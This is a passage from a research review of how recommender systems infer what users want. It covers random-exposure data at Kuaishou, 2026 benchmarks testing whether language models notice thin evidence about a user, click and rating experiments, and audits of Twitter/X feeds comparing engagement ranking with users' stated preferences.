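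Weighting would not separate the members of a household. An account with 70 cartoons and 30 crime dramas may belong to one person with two tastes, or to a child and a parent. In the second case, the profile treats two people as one, even though every entry is real and may have the right weight. The totals favour cartoons even at ten in the evening, when only the parent is watching. Hu and colleagues considered adding the time of day to their model because people tend to watch at regular hours. That might also help to tell household members apart, but not a parent and child who watch at the same times.

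### What random exposure can reveal

The most direct way to find selection errors is to show people some items chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues describe a system at Kuaishou that does this permanently. Each time the system builds a feed, it has a small fixed chance of adding one video, drawn at random from all the candidates, in a random position. The company records reactions to these videos separately. It trains one part of its model on the ordinary log and another on the random record, and uses the second part to rank videos.

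The effect of random data is clearest in the test on Yahoo songs. A model trained only on ratings people had chosen to give ranked liked songs above the others 65.7% of the time among songs people had chosen themselves and 64.6% of the time among songs picked at random. The combined model scored 65.4% and 68.4%. A company with only ordinary ratings would have slightly preferred the first model, and would not have seen that the combined model was clearly better on the random songs.

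The gains in the live feed were much smaller. In a trial on 10% of Kuaishou's traffic, the new system increased completed plays by 0.28%, the number of topics in which users showed an interest by 0.10% and the number of daily users by 0.07%. The change in watch time was not statistically significant.

Random exposure corrects for the service's selection of what people see, but the service must still interpret how they react. Long videos collect more watch time even when the service picks them at random, and a child who watches a random cartoon on a parent's account still adds to the parent's profile. In the public Kuaishou data that Zhang and colleagues used, a reaction counts as positive if the user clicks on the video. In a feed that plays videos automatically, it counts as positive if the user watches for more than seven seconds, or to the end if the video is shorter than that. Someone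 who needs eight seconds to work out what a video is about therefore counts as interested. Even a table of every user's reaction to every video would show only which videos people click on or keep watching.

The father who wanted a family dinner might see his first ten-minute recipe among the random videos and swipe past it because he was tired. The app could learn more by asking him what he thought of those videos, as Marlin and colleagues did with songs. The questions would then be about randomly chosen videos, although he would still choose whether to answer.

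## Benchmarks that test whether a system knows its evidence is thin

An app that asked the father about every video would soon annoy him, so it needs to recognise when its evidence about him is thin. A profile made of numbers is hard to check against the events behind it. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can instead write the profile in words, such as "basketball highlights" or "Italian cooking", which researchers can check against the log. In 2026 several groups published benchmarks that measure how well models handle evidence about a user. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring.

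### Interests with citations

*GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues at Meta, 2026) gave eleven language models users' activity histories, mostly from short videos. Each model had to list the user's interests in two to five words apiece and cite the events that supported each one. Another language model, acting as judge, first discards citations unrelated to the interest. The interest passes if the remaining events include two deliberate signs of approval, such as likes or shares, or three long views, or one sign of approval and two long views. It fails if they also include more than three skips or more than two dislikes. The instructions contain these thresholds, so a model cannot fail merely because it wasn't given them.

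| Claimed interest | Cited events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBA basketball highlights | One like, one share, two long views | Passes |
| Italian cooking recipes | Two long views, two skips | Fails |

The cooking interest falls one event short. In this example a view counts as long after thirty seconds, so one more cooking video left running for that time would have been enough for the interest to pass.

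Precision is the share of claimed interests that pass, and it falls when a model claims interests without support. Recall is the share of supportable interests that the model finds. Nobody has a complete list of these, so Fostiropoulos and colleagues count every interest that at least one of the tested models managed to support. They sort interests into 325 categories first, so that a model gains nothing by listing NBA trades and NBA free agents separately. The main score combines the two measures:

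combined score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model claims that a user is interested in five categories and four of those claims pass, while all the models together found support for ten categories. The model's precision is 80% (four of five), its recall is 40% (four of ten), and its combined score is 53%.

A model could still score well on precision by claiming an interest as broad as "entertainment", so the benchmark also measures specificity. The judge receives the claimed interest and 50 items, and has to pick out the cited ones, of which there are up to five. For the basketball claim, the judge found three of the four cited items, a score of 75%. The table shows the median scores of six of the models on Meta's own data.

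| Model | Precision | Recall | Combined | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 60.5% | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.5% | 59.7% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 43.9% | 56.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0% | 49.1% | 50.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.6% | 38.4% | 47.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 12.9% | 15.9% | 33.0% |

All eleven models had higher precision than recall, so their bigger weakness was missing interests, although about half of Claude 4.6's claims also lacked support. The ranking varied by dataset, with Claude 4.6 getting the best combined score on a second set of short videos and on music reviews, and GPT-5 on books. Newer models may well do better, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the ranks.

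Most failed interests had too little positive evidence. Depending on the model, 92–99% of them had fewer than two deliberate signs of approval and 74–97% had fewer than three long views, while only 1–23% had too many skips or dislikes. Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble counting events and attributing them to the right interest. But only the events a model cites count, so it also fails if it names a real interest but cites too few of the events that support it.

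A well-written profile may still be poorly supported. A smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 described interests almost as specifically as the original (78% against 79%), but with much lower precision (55% against 82%). Models also seem to overclaim more when they read less of a history at a time. GPT-OSS-120B listed 109 interests with 74% precision when it read 50 events at a time, and 49 interests with 89% precision when it read 200. Some of this difference may come from splitting the history into more pieces, each of which produces its own list.

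Fostiropoulos and colleagues checked the benchmark against a survey in which 593 real users reported their own interests. They ranked eight of the models by how well their claims matched the survey answers and again by benchmark score, and found a correlation of 0.67 between the two rankings. This does not mean that 67% of the inferred interests were right. The two smallest models came last in both rankings, which accounts for much of the agreement. The other six came in rather different orders. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, was second on the benchmark and sixth in the survey.

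The survey also shows that an inference with thin evidence is not necessarily wrong. Of the interests that GPT-OSS-120B inferred, about 59% matched the users' own answers but only 32% passed the evidence test, which suggests that many of the inferences that failed the test were true. Even for DeepSeek-R1, which matched the answers best, 38% of the inferred interests did not appear in them. These were probably a mix of mistakes and interests that users did not think to mention.

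A model can also cite an event even though it would have made the same claim without it. *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (2026) proposes two checks. The first measures whether a claim depends more on the cited events than on a comparable event the model did not cite. The second holds the evidence fixed and measures whether the claim affects the ranking. If the claim has no effect, correcting it would not change what the user sees.

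### When a confident ranking is wrong

A recommender that could estimate its own chance of error could offer a safer list, or ask the user a question, when that chance was high. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of making this estimate. The model receives up to 50 items that a user liked or clicked on, then ranks 20 candidates, one of which the user went on to choose. The ranking counts as a failure if the chosen item is not in the top ten. The comparison uses 1,000 cases each from news, books, films and local businesses.

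The simplest of the eight measures is the probability that the model assigns to its top candidate. Another has the model rank the candidates five more times and records how much the top tens differ. A third shuffles the candidates and measures how widely the model's choices spread across them. The most successful one asks the model separately for a single best item, then adds up the probability that it gives to the ten items it had ranked highest, with a low total serving as a warning.

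The table shows how often each measure gave the failed ranking the higher uncertainty when a failed and a successful ranking were compared. Guessing would score 0.5. In the middle column, each case appears five times, once with its full history and once each with only the latest one, three, five and ten items.

| Measure | Llama, full histories | Llama, full and shortened histories | Qwen, full histories |
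|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability of the top ten | 0.628 | 0.634 | 0.447 |
| Spread of choices when the candidates are shuffled | 0.546 | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| Disagreement between repeated rankings | 0.533 | 0.536 | 0.381 |
| Probability of the favourite | 0.523 | 0.536 | 0.436 |

Even the best result would be only modestly useful. With full histories, 39.3% of Llama's rankings failed. Withholding the 20% with the highest uncertainty by the best measure would have lowered the failure rate among the rest to 35.5%. With Qwen, that measure did worse than guessing, and repeated rankings agreed more often when they were wrong. Both models have only eight billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. But a company can't assume that a measure that worked on one model will work on another.

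Unexpectedly, shortening the histories did not make the rankings worse. For books, the chosen item reached the top ten 69.7% of the time with full histories and 76.8% of the time in the set that included shortened ones. One reason is that Llama often repeated the candidates in the order given or in reverse instead of ranking them. It did this in 46.1% of its rankings with full histories. For books, the rate was 29.6% with full histories and 7.1% when only the latest item remained. Recent purchases are also good predictors of the next book. The middle column therefore shows that the best measure still works when histories are short, but not that a model's confidence falls appropriately when it has less information about the user.

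A service would also benefit from identifying what is missing. If it has too little information about the user, it should ask a question, and if it has too little about the items, it should look them up. Wu and colleagues compared shortening the user's history with removing part of the items' descriptions, and checked whether each measure rose more for the change that did more harm. Measures that give a single number scored 0.50 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Another measure, which reruns the ranking with less of each kind of evidence, scored 0.675. But this measure tracks how much a ranking changes, whether for better or worse, and its score fell to 0.496 when the comparison included improvements as well as harm.

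### Asked for a choice that the history cannot support

A conversational assistant can tell its user when it lacks the evidence for a personal choice. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, September 2026) tests whether language models do this. Two models wrote pairs of requests, one valid and one flawed, based on real histories and catalogues of films, news, businesses, sports goods and books. After review and manual filtering, 4,623 flawed requests remained.

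In one pair, a reader who has been enjoying dark, apocalyptic fantasy asks which of two novels to read next. In the valid request, the reader asks for a choice based on their preference for longer books, which their history shows. The flawed request is for a choice based on their preferred format, but the history doesn't show whether they like hardbacks, paperbacks or e-books. A good answer points this out, then asks which format they prefer or makes a recommendation conditional on it. The table gives the average share of flawed requests in which the eleven tested models pointed out the problem without being prompted to look for one.

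| Flaw in the request | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The request or the history leaves the choice open | 10.0% |
| The request contradicts itself or the evidence | 62.9% |
| The answer depends on information outside the data, such as a flash sale in a nearby shop | 76.8% |
| The request asks for something the assistant cannot or should not do | 67.2% |

The first row combines 700 requests like the one about book formats with 600 that omit a necessary detail, such as how much weight a gym bench must hold. Even if every request the models caught was among the 700, they detected at most 19% of the unsupported personal choices. In most of those cases, they made a choice for the user and presented it as personal.

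In a comparison of 400 pairs, the models objected to 0.55% of the valid requests and 49.45% of the flawed ones. Developers could make them object more often before they became too cautious with valid requests.

Seven of the models also provided their written reasoning, which often identified a problem that the answer didn't mention. For flaws that leave the choice open, Chen and colleagues' figures imply that the reasoning identified the problem in about 41% of responses, but both the reasoning and the answer did so in only about 11%. Getting a model to include in its answer a problem it has already written down should be easier than getting it to detect the problem in the first place. Removing irrelevant details from the history and catalogue raised an overall score for detecting, explaining and handling the flaws from 0.53 to 0.67, so a longer record can make it harder for a model to detect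 what is missing.

Three of the eleven language models tested in this benchmark also served as its judges. Two graduate students checked 500 responses and agreed with the judges 95% of the time on whether a model had detected the problem, so the low detection rates are probably real. They agreed only 71% of the time on how well a model had handled the problem. The benchmark also does not show how often people make such requests, because models wrote the requests for the test.

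### Choosing the most useful question

Once an assistant has recognised that it needs more information, it has to decide what to ask. One method is to choose the question whose answer will most reduce its uncertainty about what to recommend. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in units called bits:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Each p is the probability that a particular item is the right one. Entropy is zero when one item is certain to be right and highest when all are equally likely. A question's expected information gain is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy after receiving an answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

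Suppose the father's app is choosing between four videos. It gives a ten-minute dinner and a short eating contest each a 40% chance of being the right one, and an hour-long roasting lesson and an hour-long restaurant documentary each a 10% chance. The entropy of these probabilities is 1.72 bits. The app could ask either whether he wants to cook this evening or whether he has time for a long video.

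| Question | Chance of "yes" | Videos left after "yes" | Videos left after "no" | Average entropy left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want to cook? | 50% | Dinner 80%, roast 20% | Contest 80%, documentary 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Do you have time for a long video? | 20% | Roast 50%, documentary 50% | Dinner 50%, contest 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.72 bits |

The question about cooking is better because either answer leaves one video clearly more likely than the rest. The app can already predict the answer to the question about time, and that answer would still leave two videos equally likely.

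An open conversation has no such list of probabilities. In *Ask to Be Sure* (August 2026), Bai, Liao and colleagues at Amazon estimated the probabilities by having a language model produce five lists of five films from the same conversation and counting how often each title appeared, with more weight for higher places. Entropy is low when the lists are nearly the same. The researchers then measured how far entropy fell after the assistant's turn and the user's reply, and trained a small model to prefer turns that produced larger falls. The training does not require knowing which film was right, and it does not favour any style of question. Bai and colleagues found that naming a few films and asking for a reaction can work as well as a general question about taste.

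They compared the method with one that rewards a model for recommending the right film and for responses that a judge model rates as interactive. The tests used two sets of film conversations, INSPIRED and ReDial.

| Training | Right film found, INSPIRED | Average turns | Right film found, ReDial | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 3.37 | 25.4% | 2.94 |
| Reward for the right film and interactivity | 26.6% | 3.12 | 30.0% | 2.86 |
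| Reward for reducing entropy after one turn | 27.9% | 3.07 | 31.6% | 2.75 |

The gains over the rival method are small, but the rival had the right answers during training and the entropy method did not.

Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, simulated the users in these conversations by playing someone with a particular film in mind, so the simulated users always had a definite answer to give. Bai and colleagues did not test the method on real people, who may not know what they want to watch, may answer carelessly or may tire of questions.

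A fall in entropy means the assistant has become more certain, but not necessarily more accurate. If the father thinks he ought to cook and so says he wants to, the app's estimate for the ten-minute dinner rises from 40% to 80%. The measured gain is the same as if he meant it, even if he then closes the recipe and looks for an eating contest.

### Good evidence for a wrong conclusion

These benchmarks provide little information about the users for whom systems have the least evidence. GISTBench leaves out people with short histories, and every user in its main dataset has at least 100 recorded events. To protect privacy, Meta built each of these users from the pooled events of at least ten real people who shared ten interests, so a profile could score perfectly without describing any real person.

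Where to draw the line between thin and adequate evidence is also partly a choice. When Fostiropoulos and colleagues made their evidence rules one step stricter, GPT-OSS-120B's combined score fell from 67.8% to 43.1%, although its profiles had not changed. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Deciding whether an event supports an interest also takes judgment. Four people labelled 1,000 such cases and all agreed on 77% of them. The researchers offer this as support for using a model as judge, but it doesn't measure how often the model agreed with the people.

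Even plentiful evidence can support a false conclusion. The person who spent two weeks reading about a friend's illness would have left dozens of long views and perhaps a few saved articles. A model that wrongly inferred a lasting interest in medical news could cite all of these, and its claim would pass the evidence test and be specific enough to score well.

*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such mistakes. It analyses recommenders built on the transformer, the design behind most language models. These recommenders predict a person's next choice by giving some past events more weight than others. When something missing from the log, such as mood or situation, drives people's choices, the model can put too much weight on a few events and become overconfident about what they mean. The father's log, for example, does not record how tired he was, yet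 three eating contests watched to the end would meet GISTBench's standard for a supported interest.

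## Experiments with participants

In an experiment, researchers can ask about things that a log leaves out, such as the father's tiredness. They can also watch someone use a feed and then ask what that person would have liked to see, or vary the conditions, for example by reordering a list without changing what is on it.

### Clicks depend on position

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues studied how students read a page of Google results. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked, which let the researchers distinguish results the students rejected from those they never saw. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more often.

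To check whether students favoured the first result simply because it was better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the top ten for others. Students still favoured whichever result was on top, even when judges found the second one more relevant. But relevance mattered too, since students looked further down the page and chose lower results more often when the order was reversed.

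Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is poor evidence that a result is good, but fairly good evidence that it is better than the results the person skipped. People mostly read from the top, so someone who clicks on the third result and skips the first two has probably seen all three and preferred the third. Such inferences agreed reasonably well with the judges. However, they can only be evidence against the existing order, because a click on the top result can't be compared with anything above it.

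### Ratings depend on the prediction

The predicted ratings that many services display can influence the ratings people then give, even though people mean a star rating, unlike a click, as a judgment. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* Participants saw a predicted rating for a television programme, then watched and rated it. The researchers had made up some of the predictions, setting them high for some participants and low for others. People who saw a high prediction gave higher ratings than people who saw a low one, and the effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was. In another experiment, which used jokes, larger distortions of the prediction produced larger shifts in the ratings.

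As an invented example, suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars without seeing a predicted rating, and that seeing one moves their rating 30% of the way towards the prediction.

| Prediction shown | Rating given | Real error of the prediction | Error the service measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.45 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 1.5 | 2.55 | 1.5 | 1.05 |

The service gets two different ratings for the same taste, and in both cases it underestimates its error by 30%. Further ratings would reduce the error. If the service predicted 3.45 for the next programme of the same quality, the viewer would rate it about 3.1. The prediction's influence on the rating therefore slows the correction but does not prevent it, as long as the viewer's taste stays the same.

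A high predicted rating may also make someone enjoy a programme more, because they expect it to be excellent. Their higher rating is then accurate, and the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. Ratings alone cannot show whether people enjoyed the programme more or only rated it higher. A service can reduce the problem by asking for a rating before it displays a prediction.

### A minute of scrolling and ten coins

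Another way to test a signal is to measure the same person's preferences in two ways. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) did this with American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they naturally would. Four posts came from sources the researchers classed as high-quality: a reliable news outlet, a fact-checker and two science publications. The other four came from an unreliable outlet, a conspiracy page and two highly partisan pages, one for each main party. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

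Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but their reactions in the mock feed showed no such preference. Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people explain this gap between the two measures, so they excluded anyone who did not show it from the final sample of twenty. The size of the gap in this sample is therefore a poor guide to its size among young adults in general.

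The recruitment figures imply that 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks showed a gap, but the test for a gap was easy to meet. It required only that a person react to a kind of low-quality post to which they had given one coin or none. Someone with no preference might give one coin to six posts and two coins to the other two. A single like on a low-quality post among those six would then count as a gap.

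The tasks also differed because participants had a limited number of coins but could react to any number of posts. They could like both a conspiracy post and a science post, but a coin spent on one was not available for the other. If the researchers had allowed only three reactions, engagement might have looked more selective. The researchers accept that people's true preferences may be impossible to establish, but regard the coins as the closer measure because participants had time to think.

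Participants mostly blamed the platforms for the gap. They said that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms earn money from it, and that the most opinionated users react most and so have the most influence on what everyone sees. One recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting a flood of them. These reasons may explain why real feeds contain so much provocative material, but not why the participants themselves reacted to it in a mock feed that no algorithm had personalised.

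In interviews, each participant then built a feed from fifteen posts for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a young conservative. These feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random orderings did. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a goal. But two who wanted an educational and trustworthy feed didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. A recommender that copied their choices would have given them the opposite of what they asked for. Two others deliberately chose posts that would keep people on the site, because they imagined themselves working for the company.

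### When people know that the system is learning

Recommenders usually treat a reaction to a song as evidence of whether the listener likes it. But people who know that a system is learning from them may react in order to influence what it plays next. Shirali used a model to calculate when such steering is worth the effort. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do it.

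They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, and analysed the behaviour of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. The player drew songs at random from the same collection whatever participants did, and only the instructions differed. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed that the study was about the general public's tastes. Before the second session, some were told that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were told nothing new.

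Participants who were told about likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the two groups should have had similar tastes. But a service that treated a missing like as a lack of interest would infer that the second group cared about far fewer songs.

Expecting recommendations also changed participants' behaviour. Those who expected them liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and clicked 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. They also spent less time on each song, perhaps because they were moving through songs quickly to give the system more feedback. They therefore looked less interested in the music than the other group when judged by listening time, but more interested when judged by button use.

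People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which could explain why mentioning likes produced more of them. It does not easily explain why participants who were told only about listening time used 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than those who were told nothing new. If participants were deliberately steering the system, information about it should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations from it, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that participants relied on what they already believed about services like Spotify. Alternatively, the promise of recommendations may have made people take the task more seriously.

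Many participants also described steering recommenders in daily life. During the study, one person had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others withhold likes from songs they enjoy to avoid getting too many similar ones, browse in private mode, or keep several accounts. Cen and colleagues put the share who definitely steer at 47%. This is only a rough estimate, because they asked ChatGPT to classify the answers in ten separate sessions and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points.

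Steering is easy to misread because it can reverse the meaning of a signal. Suppose a listener enjoys 12 of the 20 songs a service plays one evening and taps "like" on 4 of them. The service then tries a new algorithm, and the listener enjoys only 8 of 20 songs. Hoping for better songs, they tap "like" on 6 of those 8. Likes have risen by half while the number of enjoyable songs has fallen by a third. A company that judged the trial by likes would adopt the worse algorithm, a kind of mistake that Cen and colleagues warn about.

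Steering can also make a signal more useful. The thumbs-up for the hated song misrepresented the listener's opinion of it but correctly indicated the kind of music they wanted. Cen and colleagues did not test whether steering leads to better recommendations. Most services also don't tell users what the system tracks, so users have to act on guesses that may be wrong.

### An audit of real Twitter feeds

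Experiments with mock feeds and purpose-built players don't show whether the same gaps occur on real platforms. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content ...* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined the actual feeds of 806 people on Twitter, which was renamed X later that year. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025.

Researchers recruited participants in February 2023 through CloudResearch Connect, a website where people do paid online tasks. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least fifty accounts. They could take part up to four times over two and a half weeks, and the final data contain 1,730 sets of answers. Compared with Twitter users in a large national survey from 2020, the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats.

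Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts from their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. An overlay hid the posts while the extension copied them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about the posts from both feeds, mixed in random order. On average, the two feeds had 2.35 posts in common, and participants rated those only once.

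The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it reflects whom users chose to follow. If someone follows angry commentators, angry posts will appear in both feeds, so any extra anger in the personalised feed must come from the algorithm. But users might welcome it, since they may prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to select them. To test this, Milli and colleagues asked participants about each post whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, with "yes", "indifferent" and "no" as the possible answers.

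Participants also said how angry, anxious, sad or happy the post's author seemed, and how much the post made them feel each emotion. For political posts, they judged which way the post leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right.

### What the algorithm changed

Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They averaged each participant's answers for each feed and expressed the difference between feeds in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' averages spread:

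effect = average of (personalised score − chronological score) ÷ standard deviation of chronological scores

The table gives some of the results. A reader's "out-group" is the political side to which they do not belong.

| Measure | Chronological feed | Personalised feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author (0 to 4) | 0.352 | 0.545 | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.306 | 0.412 | +0.27 |
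| Happiness felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.941 | 1.030 | +0.12 |
| Share of posts hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Change in the reader's view of the out-group (−2 to 2) | −0.108 | −0.147 | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts (−1 to 1) | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts only (−1 to 1) | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |

The algorithm selected angrier and more hostile posts than the chronological feed contained. Among political posts alone, the effect on the anger their authors expressed was 0.75. Readers felt more of all four emotions with the personalised feed, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly by whether users come back.

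How a reader judges an author's feelings depends partly on the reader's own politics. The researchers therefore had GPT-4, a language model, answer the questions about the posts themselves, and its answers led to similar conclusions. This supports the findings about anger and hostility, but not the finding about what readers want, because only the readers can judge that.

Overall, participants wanted the posts in the personalised feed slightly more than those in the chronological one, but they wanted its political posts less than the chronological feed's. The algorithm must therefore have done better with posts about other things.

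The drop for political posts was real but modest. Among participants with political posts in both feeds, it was 0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to answers changing from "yes" to "indifferent" on six or seven of every hundred political posts. The algorithm chose political posts that were somewhat less welcome than the ones people would have seen without it, but even in the personalised feed, participants said "yes" to political posts much more often than "no".

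Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the personalised feed than with the chronological one. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm serves revealed preferences better than stated ones, especially in politics. That is a reasonable reading, but it compares the behaviour of people in Twitter's tests with the stated preferences of different people in the audit. The audit did not record which posts its participants clicked on or lingered over, so it cannot show that the people who reacted most to angry political posts were the ones who said they did not want them.

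The feeds also differ in two ways that the comparison doesn't separate. X's personalised feed reorders posts from followed accounts and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, while the chronological baseline shows only posts from followed accounts. Participants may have disliked some political posts because they had not chosen to follow the author, regardless of tone. An algorithm that only reordered posts from followed accounts might have done better or worse.

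The audit also doesn't settle which measure is right. People may say they do not want angry political posts because they think they shouldn't want them, just as the father ticked "healthy recipes", or they may react to posts they regret having seen. Either would produce the same answers. But the audit does make it hard to argue that the algorithm simply gives people what they would choose for themselves, since participants were given a choice and chose differently.

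### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate another feed. They scored each participant's rated posts 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the personalised feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

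But the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political out-group, and less hostile mainly because it dropped posts that attacked the reader's own side. Posts attacking the out-group were about as common as before. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this feed and the personalised one in how readers felt about either side.

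In the audit of Facebook by Agan and others, by contrast, users did not endorse the feed's tilt towards their own racial or religious group. Asking people what they want can correct a bias that they would reject. But in politics, many people seem content to prefer their own side, so asking them preserves that preference and may strengthen its influence on the feed.

In Kim and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, many participants deliberately mixed sources from left and right, and their feeds offered about as much exposure to opposing views as the engagement ranking did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that following stated preferences need not produce echo chambers. But their participants were choosing for a fictional person and looking at the feed as a whole, while the Twitter users were judging one post at a time for themselves. Someone can believe that a good feed should include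 opposing views and still say "no" to each opposing post.

The simulation also had very few posts to choose from. The two feeds of ten posts had 2.35 in common on average, so together they contained about eighteen different posts, and choosing the best ten meant removing only seven or eight. Algorithms had already selected about half of those posts for engagement. Polite posts from the other side may have been too rare for participants to show that they wanted them.

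The method of breaking ties also affected the feed. An average score of about 0.5 means that participants said "yes" to at least half the posts, so a typical person had nine or more posts tied for the ten places. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, the feed contained far fewer hostile posts and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. Because a three-point question leaves many posts tied, a designer can pursue other aims when choosing among them without overruling any answer.

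### The feed since 2023

The feed has changed since the audit. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the code released in January 2026 predicts engagement with a model adapted from the language model Grok-1, without the hand-designed features of earlier versions. X adds in its May 2026 notes that the system now also uses information such as followed topics and shared connections.

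X still ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted reactions, so a gap between what users react to and what they want could persist. Its size could be quite different, however, because X has changed the model, the weights and the set of predicted reactions. The published code does not show whether the gap remains or how large it is. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considers the newer code less transparent than it appears. Earlier versions contained visible rules, such as a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. Researchers have to look at real feeds again to learn what it selects.

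Milli and colleagues cite a separate 2023 audit by Bouchaud and others which, like their own, found more emotional posts in Twitter's personalised feed than in the chronological one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) extends Milli and colleagues' analysis by studying which accounts the algorithm made more visible, but it uses the same data, so it is not an independent check.

Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extremely frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The researchers analysed roughly 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and participants' enjoyment of the platform didn't fall. If participants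 had wanted the toxic posts, seeing fewer of them should have made the feed less enjoyable. But the weekly questions were about the overall experience, so they don't show which posts participants wanted.

### Whether the gap lasts

The largest of the later experiments lasted long enough to show some effects of using an algorithmic feed over time. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the personalised or chronological feed in the summer of 2023. About seven weeks later, 4,965 of them answered a final survey.

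Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the personalised one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but made no significant difference to their wellbeing. This is consistent with the extra use being worth little to them, although a general question about life satisfaction could easily miss a small benefit or harm from one app. Gauthier and colleagues did not ask participants which posts they wanted, so the experiment does not repeat the audit's central test.

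The experiment does reveal a weakness in the audit's baseline. People who switched to the personalised feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the personalised feed, so the algorithm has partly shaped whom many people follow. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which may have made the audit's two feeds more alike. If so, the audit may understate the algorithm's effect on what people see.

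People who switched in the other direction, from the personalised feed to the chronological one, showed no significant change in their political attitudes or in the kinds of account they followed. An experiment that turns an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm had when people first used it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this as one reason why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on political attitudes from replacing the personalised feed. They caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the study could not measure.

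What people say they want could also change. In the Twitter audit, 169 people took part in all four rounds, but the main analysis averages each person's answers over the rounds, so it does not show how stable they were. No one used the feed that Milli and colleagues built from those answers. After a month with fewer angry posts, people might be relieved, or they might find the feed dull and wish they had answered differently. To find out, researchers would have to let people use such a feed and then ask them again.

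## Surveys and individual reports from users of live systems

Several platforms already ask people about their feeds as they use them. A question appears with a video, and the viewer can answer with one tap or ignore it. Because it gets few answers, the platform trains a model on them to predict what people would have said about the other videos. It adds this prediction to the ranking score, alongside the predicted likes and shares.

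### A satisfaction question on Kuaishou

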